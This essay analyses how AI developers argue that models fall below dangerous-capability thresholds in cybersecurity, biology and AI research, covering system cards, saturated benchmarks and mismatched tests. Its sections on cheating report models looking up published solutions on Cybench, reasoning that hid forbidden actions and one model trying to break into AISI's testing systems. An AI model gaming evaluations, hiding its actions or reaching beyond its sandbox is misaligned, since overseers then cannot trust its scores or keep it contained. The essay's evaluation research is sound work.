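By July 2026, OpenAI was using the inability argument at a higher capability level. It treated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, as High but ruled out Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored 96.7% on 63 capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI had chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Irregular also found that Sol solved all 22 of its medium and hard short challenges at least once.

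OpenAI's main evidence against a Critical rating came from VulnLMP, an internal test that uses real, widely deployed software, including browsers. The model gets the source code and can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for several days. A crash counts only as a lead. To earn more credit, the model must produce a reproducible result, and a separate verifier must confirm its effect on security.

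Sol found credible memory flaws in hardened programs. In some cases, it developed exploitation primitives, the building blocks that let an attacker read or change memory or redirect a program. GPT-5.5 had only been able to crash a program with one flaw, but Sol turned that flaw into a controlled primitive.

But Sol did not produce a complete working exploit chain on its own. OpenAI said the main bottleneck was poor judgement in developing exploits. The model had trouble deciding which leads to pursue further and turning crashes into control over the program. OpenAI counted the result as "evidence against classifying it as Critical under the Preparedness Framework".

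In a public announcement, OpenAI said more cautiously that Sol "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit under the conditions tested". It added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

VulnLMP met the condition on difficulty better than Google's test did, because it used hardened real-world software, the kind of target that the exploit route to Critical concerns. OpenAI also used a large computing budget. The campaigns included supervision and redirection. If people provided it, Sol failed with more help than the definition of Critical allows, which makes the failure stronger evidence of inability.

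Sol could find some new flaws. In another Irregular test, FrontierCyber, it solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved current software and hardware. One flaw it found allowed users with read-only access to a widely deployed database system to change and delete data. But the Critical definition requires exploits of all severity levels in many hardened systems, so a few such discoveries would not be enough.

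The evidence on the other route to Critical, novel attacks from a high-level goal, was less direct. These are the results that came closest to testing it:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | About 25% | 28% |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life, completed attempts | Not reported | 0 of 10 |
| Doing Life, attempts that reached step 21 of 23 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

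Sol solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. The UK AI Security Institute considers two of its simulated corporate networks, Doing Life and The Last Ones, similar in overall difficulty, although Doing Life has more protection, including antivirus software on every machine.

The Last Ones shows that Sol could take over at least one kind of corporate network, so its zero on Doing Life does not show a general inability to do so. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if it already had access and was directed to attack. The ten failures on Doing Life are also consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

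These results don't show that Sol was Critical, because neither network had the active defences of a well-protected company. Irregular also found that the model was still limited in attacking hardened targets, coordinating an operation, and avoiding detection. But for this route, OpenAI had to infer inability from partial successes and known weaknesses, rather than from a clear failure at the task in the definition.

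OpenAI ruled out Critical capability for Sol and extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the family, because they were less capable on tests such as capture-the-flag challenges. This assumes that models rank in the same order on component tests and on the whole task. GPT-5.2-Codex had been an exception, since it was OpenAI's strongest model on professional capture-the-flag challenges at the time but passed one fewer range scenario than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A difference that small could be luck, and Terra and Luna would have had to outperform a larger model by much more than that to reach Critical. The assumption was therefore reasonable, but it would have been risky if Sol had come close to the threshold.

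### How long the rule-outs lasted

A rule-out applies to one model, so a stronger successor does not make it false. But once there is a stronger successor, the rule-out no longer provides assurance that the developer's most capable model is below the threshold. The table shows the time from each rule-out to the developer's first contrary finding about a later model.

| Rule-out | Date | Later finding | Time between |
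|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 below High | August 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 79 days |
| GPT-5.2-Codex below High | 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 49 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical | 9 July 2026 | Critical not ruled out for Astra, 7 August 2026 | 29 days |
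| GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical | 9 July 2026 | Astra judged Critical, 1 September 2026 | 54 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level | November 2025 | Same rule-out for Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | At least 3 months |

The short intervals partly reflect how often OpenAI releases models, so they don't necessarily show that the tests were poor. If a company releases a stronger model every seven weeks, its last finding that a model is below a threshold will come about seven weeks before a model crosses it, even if every test is perfect. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as High rather than Critical, so the finding that its best model was below Critical had held for at least six months before Astra, not just for the weeks after Sol's release.

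The individual failures are more informative, because some can be compared with later results on the same test. GPT-5 failed four range scenarios, and about three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. The failure on Medium Command and Control lasted 79 days. The number of CyScenarioBench tasks solved rose from none in December 2025 to 7 of 11 in July 2026. These failures probably reflected real limitations, but those limitations lasted only months.

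OpenAI's last finding that a model was below the High threshold held for seven weeks, until GPT-5.3-Codex. That was less time than OpenAI needed to build that model's safeguards, but it had started preparing earlier. In November, it said it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future, and the Safety Advisory Group recommended faster investment in safeguards while recommending against the High label. The inability argument can therefore support releasing a particular model without supporting a delay in preparing for the next one.

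A developer that rules out a dangerous ability could make that finding more useful by estimating how long it will hold. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it assessed risks from automated AI research and from models acting independently of people. It estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. If the trend continued for another six months, models would still fall short of 20-hour tasks, which METR considered insufficient for these dangers. It concluded that further development was unlikely to enable them within six months without a significant break in the trend.

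A similar forecast in cybersecurity would need more than a count of completed operations, because that count can stay at zero while a model improves. We can't tell from Google's score of 0 out of 13 whether Gemini 3 Pro usually failed at the first exploit or just before the end. On Doing Life, three of Sol's ten attempts came within two steps of finishing, which suggests that a modest improvement could complete the attack.

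## The case that saturated component tests no longer count as evidence

When a model passes the component tests but fails the end-to-end test, a developer can also discount the passes by arguing that the component tests have become so easy that dangerous and harmless models both pass them. If so, the two results may not conflict, because only the end-to-end test gave any information about whether the model is dangerous.

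### How much a pass can show

A test result is evidence of danger only to the extent that a dangerous model is more likely to produce it than a harmless one. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the model is above the capability threshold, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is below it. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

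where the prior odds express what the developer believed before the test and the posterior odds what it should believe afterwards.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a model is above the threshold. It runs a test that 99% of models above the threshold and 95% of models below it would pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, so it raises the odds to 0.26 and the probability to about 21%. Passing three such tests would raise the probability only to 22%, even if the results were independent.

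Failing the same test would be much more informative. It would multiply the odds by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and lower the probability to about 5%. The table compares this test with a harder one, again starting from 20%.

| | Harder test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of models above the threshold | 90% | 99% |
| Pass rate of models below the threshold | 10% | 95% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 69% | 21% |
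| Probability of danger after a fail | 3% | 5% |
| Chance that the model fails | 74% | 4% |

A model's failure on a component test is still reassuring after the test is saturated, but the developer will almost never see one. Saturation therefore leaves the developer with one less way to reassure people, but it is little reason for alarm.

The argument shows only that a high score isn't enough to conclude that the model is dangerous, not that the model is safe. A pass barely changes the developer's estimate of the danger, and in the earlier example a 20% chance of danger was already enough to justify safeguards.

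Anthropic relies on the same asymmetry in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. One group of its CTF challenges involves breaking into programs on a remote server. Anthropic considers these effective for ruling out danger, because a model without that skill is unlikely to run an operation alone or give an expert much help.

Anthropic treats one of its test suites for AI research the same way. A score below 0.6 would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, while a higher score only calls for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out that ability, but it did not conclude that the model had it.

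### How the tests filled up

Component tests were informative as recently as 2024. That year, OpenAI gave its o1 model 12 attempts at each CTF challenge, and o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones. By December 2025, OpenAI listed only the professional challenges in its report on GPT-5.2-Codex, and it had retired those too by the time it assessed Astra.

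Anthropic's main public component test was Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Opus 4.6 and reported these averages for single attempts:

| Model | Single-attempt success on Cybench |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% |

Opus 4.6 solved every challenge when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

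Claude Mythos Preview then solved each of 35 Cybench challenges in all ten attempts. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results at all. The cyber sections of two later documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, leave out Cybench and concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

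Outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company's short tasks, including some it had rated hard, as mostly saturated for some recent models. At the time, no model had solved any of its new long scenarios. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose team had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and by late 2025 considered them "totally saturated" and "useless". Irregular supplies the newer tests and Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so both have a commercial interest in this view, but the developers' own scores support it.

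Some of these statements are too broad, however. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber evaluations, but the model scored 66% on one of them, CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview later scored 83%. Opus 4.6 also solved only five of the seven challenges that involved breaking into programs on a server.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert. Average success on apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year of experience, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% among models released up to October 2025. In 2025 AISI also saw the first model complete expert-level tasks, which typically call for more than ten years of experience. In a graded set like this, the lower levels should saturate first, while the upper levels stay informative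 for longer. The saturation argument therefore applies to particular tests, not to component tests in general.

### Whether harmless models also pass

A test on which every frontier model scores 100% could still be good evidence of danger, because every frontier model might be dangerous. Such a test would not separate frontier models from one another, but it might separate them from harmless models. The saturation argument holds only if models below the danger threshold also pass.

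The best evidence for this comes from comparing Anthropic's models on a harder task. Given repeated attempts, both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. But Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic had it write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser.

Anthropic later turned this work into a formal test that gave each model 50 groups of crashes from an older version of Firefox and asked for an exploit that would run the attacker's code, with the browser's sandbox and some other protections removed. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most exploitable flaws and used four of them to take control. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. A model can score 100% on Cybench and still rarely succeed in attacking a browser, even one without its main protection.

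OpenAI's results give similar but weaker evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, did no better on professional CTFs than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had placed below High. If OpenAI was right about GPT-5.2-Codex, a model below the threshold could match one treated as above it on that test. But OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex based on a small difference in consistency. If that was a mistake, both models may have been High.

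Whether a saturated test still counts as evidence also depends on the threshold. A perfect Cybench score could be reasonable evidence that a model would help an amateur break into a poorly protected website, but almost no evidence that it could attack hardened systems. Anthropic's policy set no formal cybersecurity threshold when the company released Opus 4.6, so Cybench's saturation could not be judged against one.

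The 95% pass rate in the earlier example is hypothetical. To estimate the real figure, testers would need a sample of models they already knew to be harmless, and they could know that only from other tests.

Developers could use saturation as an excuse. If a developer says in advance that a test matters, then discounts it as soon as a model passes, the developer can only use the test to reassure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model had saturated Anthropic's cyber evaluations, "but they say it's fine".

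That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did not treat the full scores as harmless. It reported that its own testing had found abilities it had expected to see only later, and it added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, including faster detection and, potentially, real-time blocking of malicious traffic. It did this even though Opus 4.6 had failed many of the hardest tasks. Anthropic discounted the benchmarks as a measure of progress and relied on other evidence of danger.

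### Passes that models obtained by cheating

A pass is also weaker evidence if the model did not use the skill the test was meant to measure. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examines how often this happens on Cybench. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, a company that builds and tests AI for security work, ran 22 models from seven developers on the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty challenges.

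Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 traces (records of what a model did). The models could use the web, and each run lasted at most 30 minutes. The team counted looking for a published solution or searching the test's files for the answer as cheating, but not looking up a general hacking technique. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every trace, and people reviewed the cases still in dispute.

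With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. All but one of the 22 models cheated. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved 26.1% of the challenges without any sign of cheating.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the models' real ability was 26.1%. A model that looks up the answer might have been able to solve the challenge anyway. Results under the other two instructions suggest that this was often true:

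| Instruction to the model | Passed | Passed without cheating | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

When the team forbade cheating, honest solves rose to about 35%. The original pass rate of 41.5% therefore overstated what the models could do by perhaps six or seven points, rather than fifteen. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 challenges without the instruction, only eight of them honestly, but solved 20 honestly with it.

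The inflation also varied widely between models, so readers can't correct for it by cutting every score by the same proportion. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges and solved 2 of them honestly, while GPT-5.5 passed 19 and solved 15 honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. They ran each combination only once, though, and estimate that chance alone could shift a model's result by about four challenges.

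Earlier audits had found much less cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of Cybench logs. Another research group found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). The difference is partly due to definitions. Dreadnode counted any search for a specific challenge's solution as cheating, even if the model didn't find one, so some of its 78 passes may not have depended on cheating. Dreadnode also tested models without telling them not to cheat, whereas other tests may include that instruction by default.

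Cheating affects passes and fails differently. Take the harder test from the first table, which 90% of models above the threshold and 10% of models below it would pass honestly. Now suppose that a model that can't solve the test has a 30% chance of getting the answer by cheating. The pass rates become

- above the threshold: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 93%
- below the threshold: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%

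The likelihood ratio for a pass drops from 9 to about 2.5, so a pass now raises the probability of danger from 20% to 39%, instead of to 69%. The ratio for a fail stays at 0.07/0.63, or one ninth, because cheating that is equally likely to work for both kinds of model reduces their failure rates by the same proportion. Cheating can therefore weaken the evidence from a test long before the scores reach 100%.

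It is uncertain how much of this applies to the developers' own scores. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published safety documents of all seven developers. Four of the developers test for cyber skills, and none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not report doing the same in cybersecurity. OpenAI has described some shortcuts that GPT-5.3-Codex took, but these were on its range, not its component tests.

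However, 96% of the cheating that Dreadnode found in runs without an instruction involved web search. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a code editor and a terminal for its cyber tests and did not list a search tool. If the model could not reach the internet, it could not use the main method of cheating. A model may still remember published solutions from its training data, and the challenges in Dreadnode's study date from 2022 to 2024.

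The two organisations' scores for Opus 4.6 do not settle the matter either. Depending on the instruction, the model honestly solved between 12 and 17 of Dreadnode's 23 challenges (52% to 74%), well short of the 93% that Anthropic reported. But Dreadnode used a 30-minute limit and the same set-up for every model, which could explain the gap even if the model did not cheat in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also later found that its grader had marked some correct answers as incorrect, which made some of its scores too low.

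AISI, which checks for cheating in its own tests, found lower rates. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that lies outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. An automated monitor looked for this in cyber tests of five models, none of which had been prompted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

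| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. They also count attempts rather than successes. AISI staff read the transcripts before the institute publishes a capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no published result came from cheating. AISI's scores are therefore better evidence of skill than scores from a developer that checks only whether the flag is correct.

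This checking takes time, and there is no easy substitute for it. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous skill. AISI once set a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept looking for a way around it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It failed, but AISI said the attempt could have worked if those systems had been less secure. On a plain count of passes and fails, this run would be a fail and would look like a sign of inability.

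### What saturated tests can still measure

The main reply to the saturation argument is that a test all the models can pass can still show which ones pass it more reliably or cheaply. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on Cybench when given 30 attempts per challenge. But a model with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time, so this kind of score can approach its maximum while a model still fails most of its attempts. Single-attempt scores still improved clearly from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

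Reliability also affects cost, because a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed. A model with a 60% chance on every challenge would need about 1.7 attempts per success, and one with a 93% chance would need about 1.1. OpenAI gives cost as one reason for scoring CVE-Bench on single attempts.

Single-attempt scores eventually reach the ceiling too. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its Cybench attempts, so no later model can be more consistent on that test. The cost of each success can keep falling even after scores stop rising. If two models score 100% and one costs a tenth as much to run, an attacker with a fixed budget could use the cheaper one against ten times as many targets. A developer that drops a saturated test loses a simple way to track that cost.

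Saturated tests are also useful for models behind the frontier, particularly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't withdraw them after release or rely on monitoring to catch misuse, so evidence that such a model lacks a dangerous skill is especially valuable beforehand. Cybench can still provide some. When Dreadnode told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, these were the honest solves out of 23:

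| Model | Weights | Honest solves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Open | 9 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 could be chance, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro is too large to be. A joint British and American assessment published by AISI also found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. Models at this level could still realistically fail a basic test, so running one can still change a developer's mind.

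For a frontier model, an unexpected failure on an easy test is more likely to mean that something went wrong with the test. Under one of Dreadnode's instructions, xAI's Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages and used no tools in 13 of them. Under the other two, it passed five and four challenges. The researchers excluded the run because the model had not made a valid attempt, and counting it would have understated what the model could do.

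## The case that the end-to-end tasks did not match the thresholds

Once every leading model passes the component tests, a developer that wants to place a model below a threshold has to rely on longer tasks or a substitute for them. Outside critics who compared those tasks with the wording of the thresholds argue that some are easier than the operation the threshold describes, so a model that passes may still be unable to carry out that operation. They also argue that some tasks are harder or narrower than the threshold requires, or that testers ran them badly, so a model may fail and still meet the threshold.

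### What a mismatch does to the evidence

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are above a threshold and 800 are below it. If 98% of the models below the threshold fail an end-to-end test and 30% of those above it fail, then 784 models below and 60 above fail, for a total of 844. Failing the test therefore lowers the probability that a model is above the threshold from 20% to 60/844, or about 7%.

If the task is so hard, or the tester runs it so badly, that models above the threshold fail 80% of the time, then 160 of them fail. The probability that a failing model is above the threshold is then 160/944, or about 17%, so the tester learns almost nothing from a fail. The last column of this table adds a task that is too easy.

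| | Reasonable match | Too hard or badly run | Too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold that fail | 30% | 80% | 2% |
| Models below the threshold that fail | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Probability of being above after a fail | 7% | 17% | 1% |
| Probability of being above after a pass | 90% | 71% | 33% |

A mismatched test can therefore still be informative. A pass on a task that is too hard is still alarming, and a fail on one that is too easy is very reassuring. The criticism is reasonable when a developer relies on a fail on a task that is too hard or a pass on one that is too easy. Even the reasonably matched task leaves a 7% probability after a fail, which is above the 5% at which safeguards were worth having in the earlier example.

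### Ranges that are easier than the threshold

One way to reach OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity is to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI concedes that its range, which lacks defences and monitoring, contains no such targets. OpenAI is also concerned with harm on a larger scale than any one scenario. Its threat model covers sustained campaigns, often with custom tools and infrastructure, and excludes opportunistic crime such as basic phishing.

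The concession is slightly too broad, because the EDR Evasion scenario includes software that detects attacks. It is closer to the wording of the threshold than most of the other scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. The model's 80% pass rate is therefore little evidence about whether it could automate attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI did not claim otherwise, since a pass only meets a canary threshold.

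Anthropic's treatment of its ranges is harder to defend. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined it in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Anthropic had called its network challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk. It then reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three ranges, and Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them. Anthropic still ruled out dangerous capabilities. If the ranges were too easy for passing them to indicate danger, Anthropic needed to say what a dangerous model would do that Opus 4 had not.

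Testers have since removed some of these simplifications. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

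The same complaint applies to some of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. When Irregular tested it on real software, the model ran its own code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. An attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation. OpenAI's experts saw Astra escape a sandbox, so the rating does not depend on Irregular's easier test.

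### Results with no stated bar

Stein-Perlman's main charge is that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, or which results would have changed their minds. Without that, an outsider can't tell whether a task is too easy or too hard. These are some of the cases he gives from 2025:

| Model | What the developer ruled out | Evidence it gave | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
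| OpenAI's o3 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats | Four sets of questions on knowledge and troubleshooting | o3 did well on one set and matched or beat experts on the rest |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | Six multiple-choice tests | No comparison with people |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | The bioweapons capabilities that require ASL-3 safeguards | Many tests, plus comparisons with Claude Opus 4 | A model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous |
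| OpenAI's models in cybersecurity | Dangerous cyber capabilities | Too little success on professional CTFs, and no range scenarios solved without supplied solver code | One model solved 70% of the CTFs, and OpenAI gave no score that would indicate danger |

Most of the biology evidence in the table comes from question sets. Developers used them to judge whether a model could help with a whole project, because they had no end-to-end test. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety, although Google did not publish its cyber thresholds either.

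*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) measures how much developers left out by comparing their reports with STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. For the best-reported test in each, Anthropic's report on Opus 4 met 11 of 23 at least partly, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, so secrecy about dangerous information can't explain all the gaps.

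OpenAI's later cyber reports partly answer Stein-Perlman by linking each test to a skill and a scoring rule. In the GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI says the model passed all three canary thresholds but doesn't give the pass marks.

### Righetti's two questions

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Luca Righetti, 2024) sets out a simple check for claims that a model falls below a risk threshold. It discusses OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, released in September 2024, for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's framework at the time rated a model as high risk if it could enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI rated o1-preview below high risk because "creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

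OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test, so it cited three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins. Righetti argued that a test like these is evidence that a model cannot help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than providing that help and the model clearly fails it.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview's score | Clearly failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory procedures | Probably | 81%, against about 79% for experts with internet access | No |
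| Tacit knowledge: details that papers tend to omit | Plausibly, but OpenAI shared no example questions | About 69%, with no expert score published | Unclear |
| Cloning Scenarios: predicting the results of multi-step DNA experiments | Probably not | 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing | It fell well short of experts |

None of the three tests met both conditions. The model passed the test that was probably easier than the threat and clearly trailed experts on the one that was probably harder. FutureHouse built Cloning Scenarios to show whether models can assist professional biologists. Experts typically need 10 to 60 minutes and special software for each question, while some biological threats require no cloning.

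Righetti also suspected that o1-preview might have done better with that software, but the evidence at the time didn't support this. The US AI Safety Institute gave such tools to o1-preview and several other models and found no clear effect on the cloning test.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI tested the model alone, while the threshold concerns a person using it. On an earlier set of biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% on such questions by itself. Righetti warned that the questions or the scoring may have changed between the two tests. If they did not, novices more than doubled their scores with help from a model that could answer almost none of the questions alone.

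The choice of stand-in can also change the result. The creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, noted in a comment on Righetti's article that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 48% and 53%. On BioLP-bench, they scored 7% and 17%. A developer could therefore make the gap between two models look smaller or larger by choosing a different test of roughly the same skill.

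Righetti praised OpenAI for publishing enough to make this criticism possible. He concluded that he could not tell from the tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, and that OpenAI might not be able to either. His employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three tests.

### Biology tests that can err in both directions

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use biological weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines that decision and the biology tests of eight developers.

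The critics' main objection is that passing the tests is easier than reaching the threshold. Making a weapon takes physical skill, learned by practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Question sets don't measure physical skill, and existing tests account for laboratory access at most marginally. ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its creators inserted into published procedures, but an attacker could read the correct version. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model could help an amateur build a weapon.

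Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified. The tests cover a fair part of the process, the models did well on them, and experts disagree about how much the missing parts matter. That was enough to make the danger plausible, and Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule the danger out.

They also found a possible example of the opposite error. Anthropic had run a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. The internet group's baseline score was 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, which would be 125%. Anthropic didn't state the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, even a perfect score would be only four times the baseline. Every model, dangerous or not, would then fall below the threshold, so the result would leave the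 probability in the worked example at 20%.

Stein-Perlman called this threshold absurd. The threshold did not keep Opus 4 from getting the stronger safeguards. But Anthropic also listed thresholds when it placed Sonnet 4 below ASL-3, mostly without saying which ones the decision depended on. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift. It estimated the connection with a probabilistic model and funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

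A laboratory trial would be more realistic, but Ho and Berg point out that it could either overstate or understate the danger. It would overstate the danger if the task were too simple or the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if the trial ended too soon or the volunteers were less determined than a real attacker. One trial can have flaws of both kinds, so its designers need to estimate which error is larger before they draw a conclusion from its success rate.

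### When the developer asks for more than the threshold does

Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint about Claude Opus 4.6 in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* (2026). Anthropic's next biology threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In a trial of creative biology, participants who used the model scored about twice as high as those who did not. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold, noting that experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

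Mowshowitz replied that some people would call doubled performance substantial uplift, and that the failure of every plan was "not all that comforting". The threshold concerns how much a model helps, and a programme with its own scientists could repair a flawed plan. But doubling a low score may mean little in practice, and the expert testers found the model inconsistent on novel problems. Neither side can settle the matter without a definition of "substantial". Anthropic said its threat model for this level was still preliminary, which Mowshowitz considered unacceptable.

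His objection to Anthropic's handling of AI research is easier to assess. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

According to Mowshowitz, the survey asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have answered no, so all 16 could have answered no even if their average estimate was substantial. Anthropic had to rule the ability out, which requires a much lower probability. Five of the 16 had at first called replacement likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-up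 had pressured them.

Anthropic described this rule-out as more tenuous than the one for any previous model. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release but worried that the same procedure would fail for a stronger model. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, he argued that when a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests.

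Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that question sets can rarely rule out a danger any more, and that the alternatives are quick staff surveys or slow, expensive trials. He asked whether society would then wait to act until someone had shown that the whole harmful process clearly worked. A developer that cites the lack of a successful plan is close to adopting that standard, even if its written threshold is much lower.

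### Tests that developers ran badly

A well-chosen task can still mislead if elicitation is poor. Stein-Perlman argued in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that this happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, and Anthropic said the model couldn't do them.

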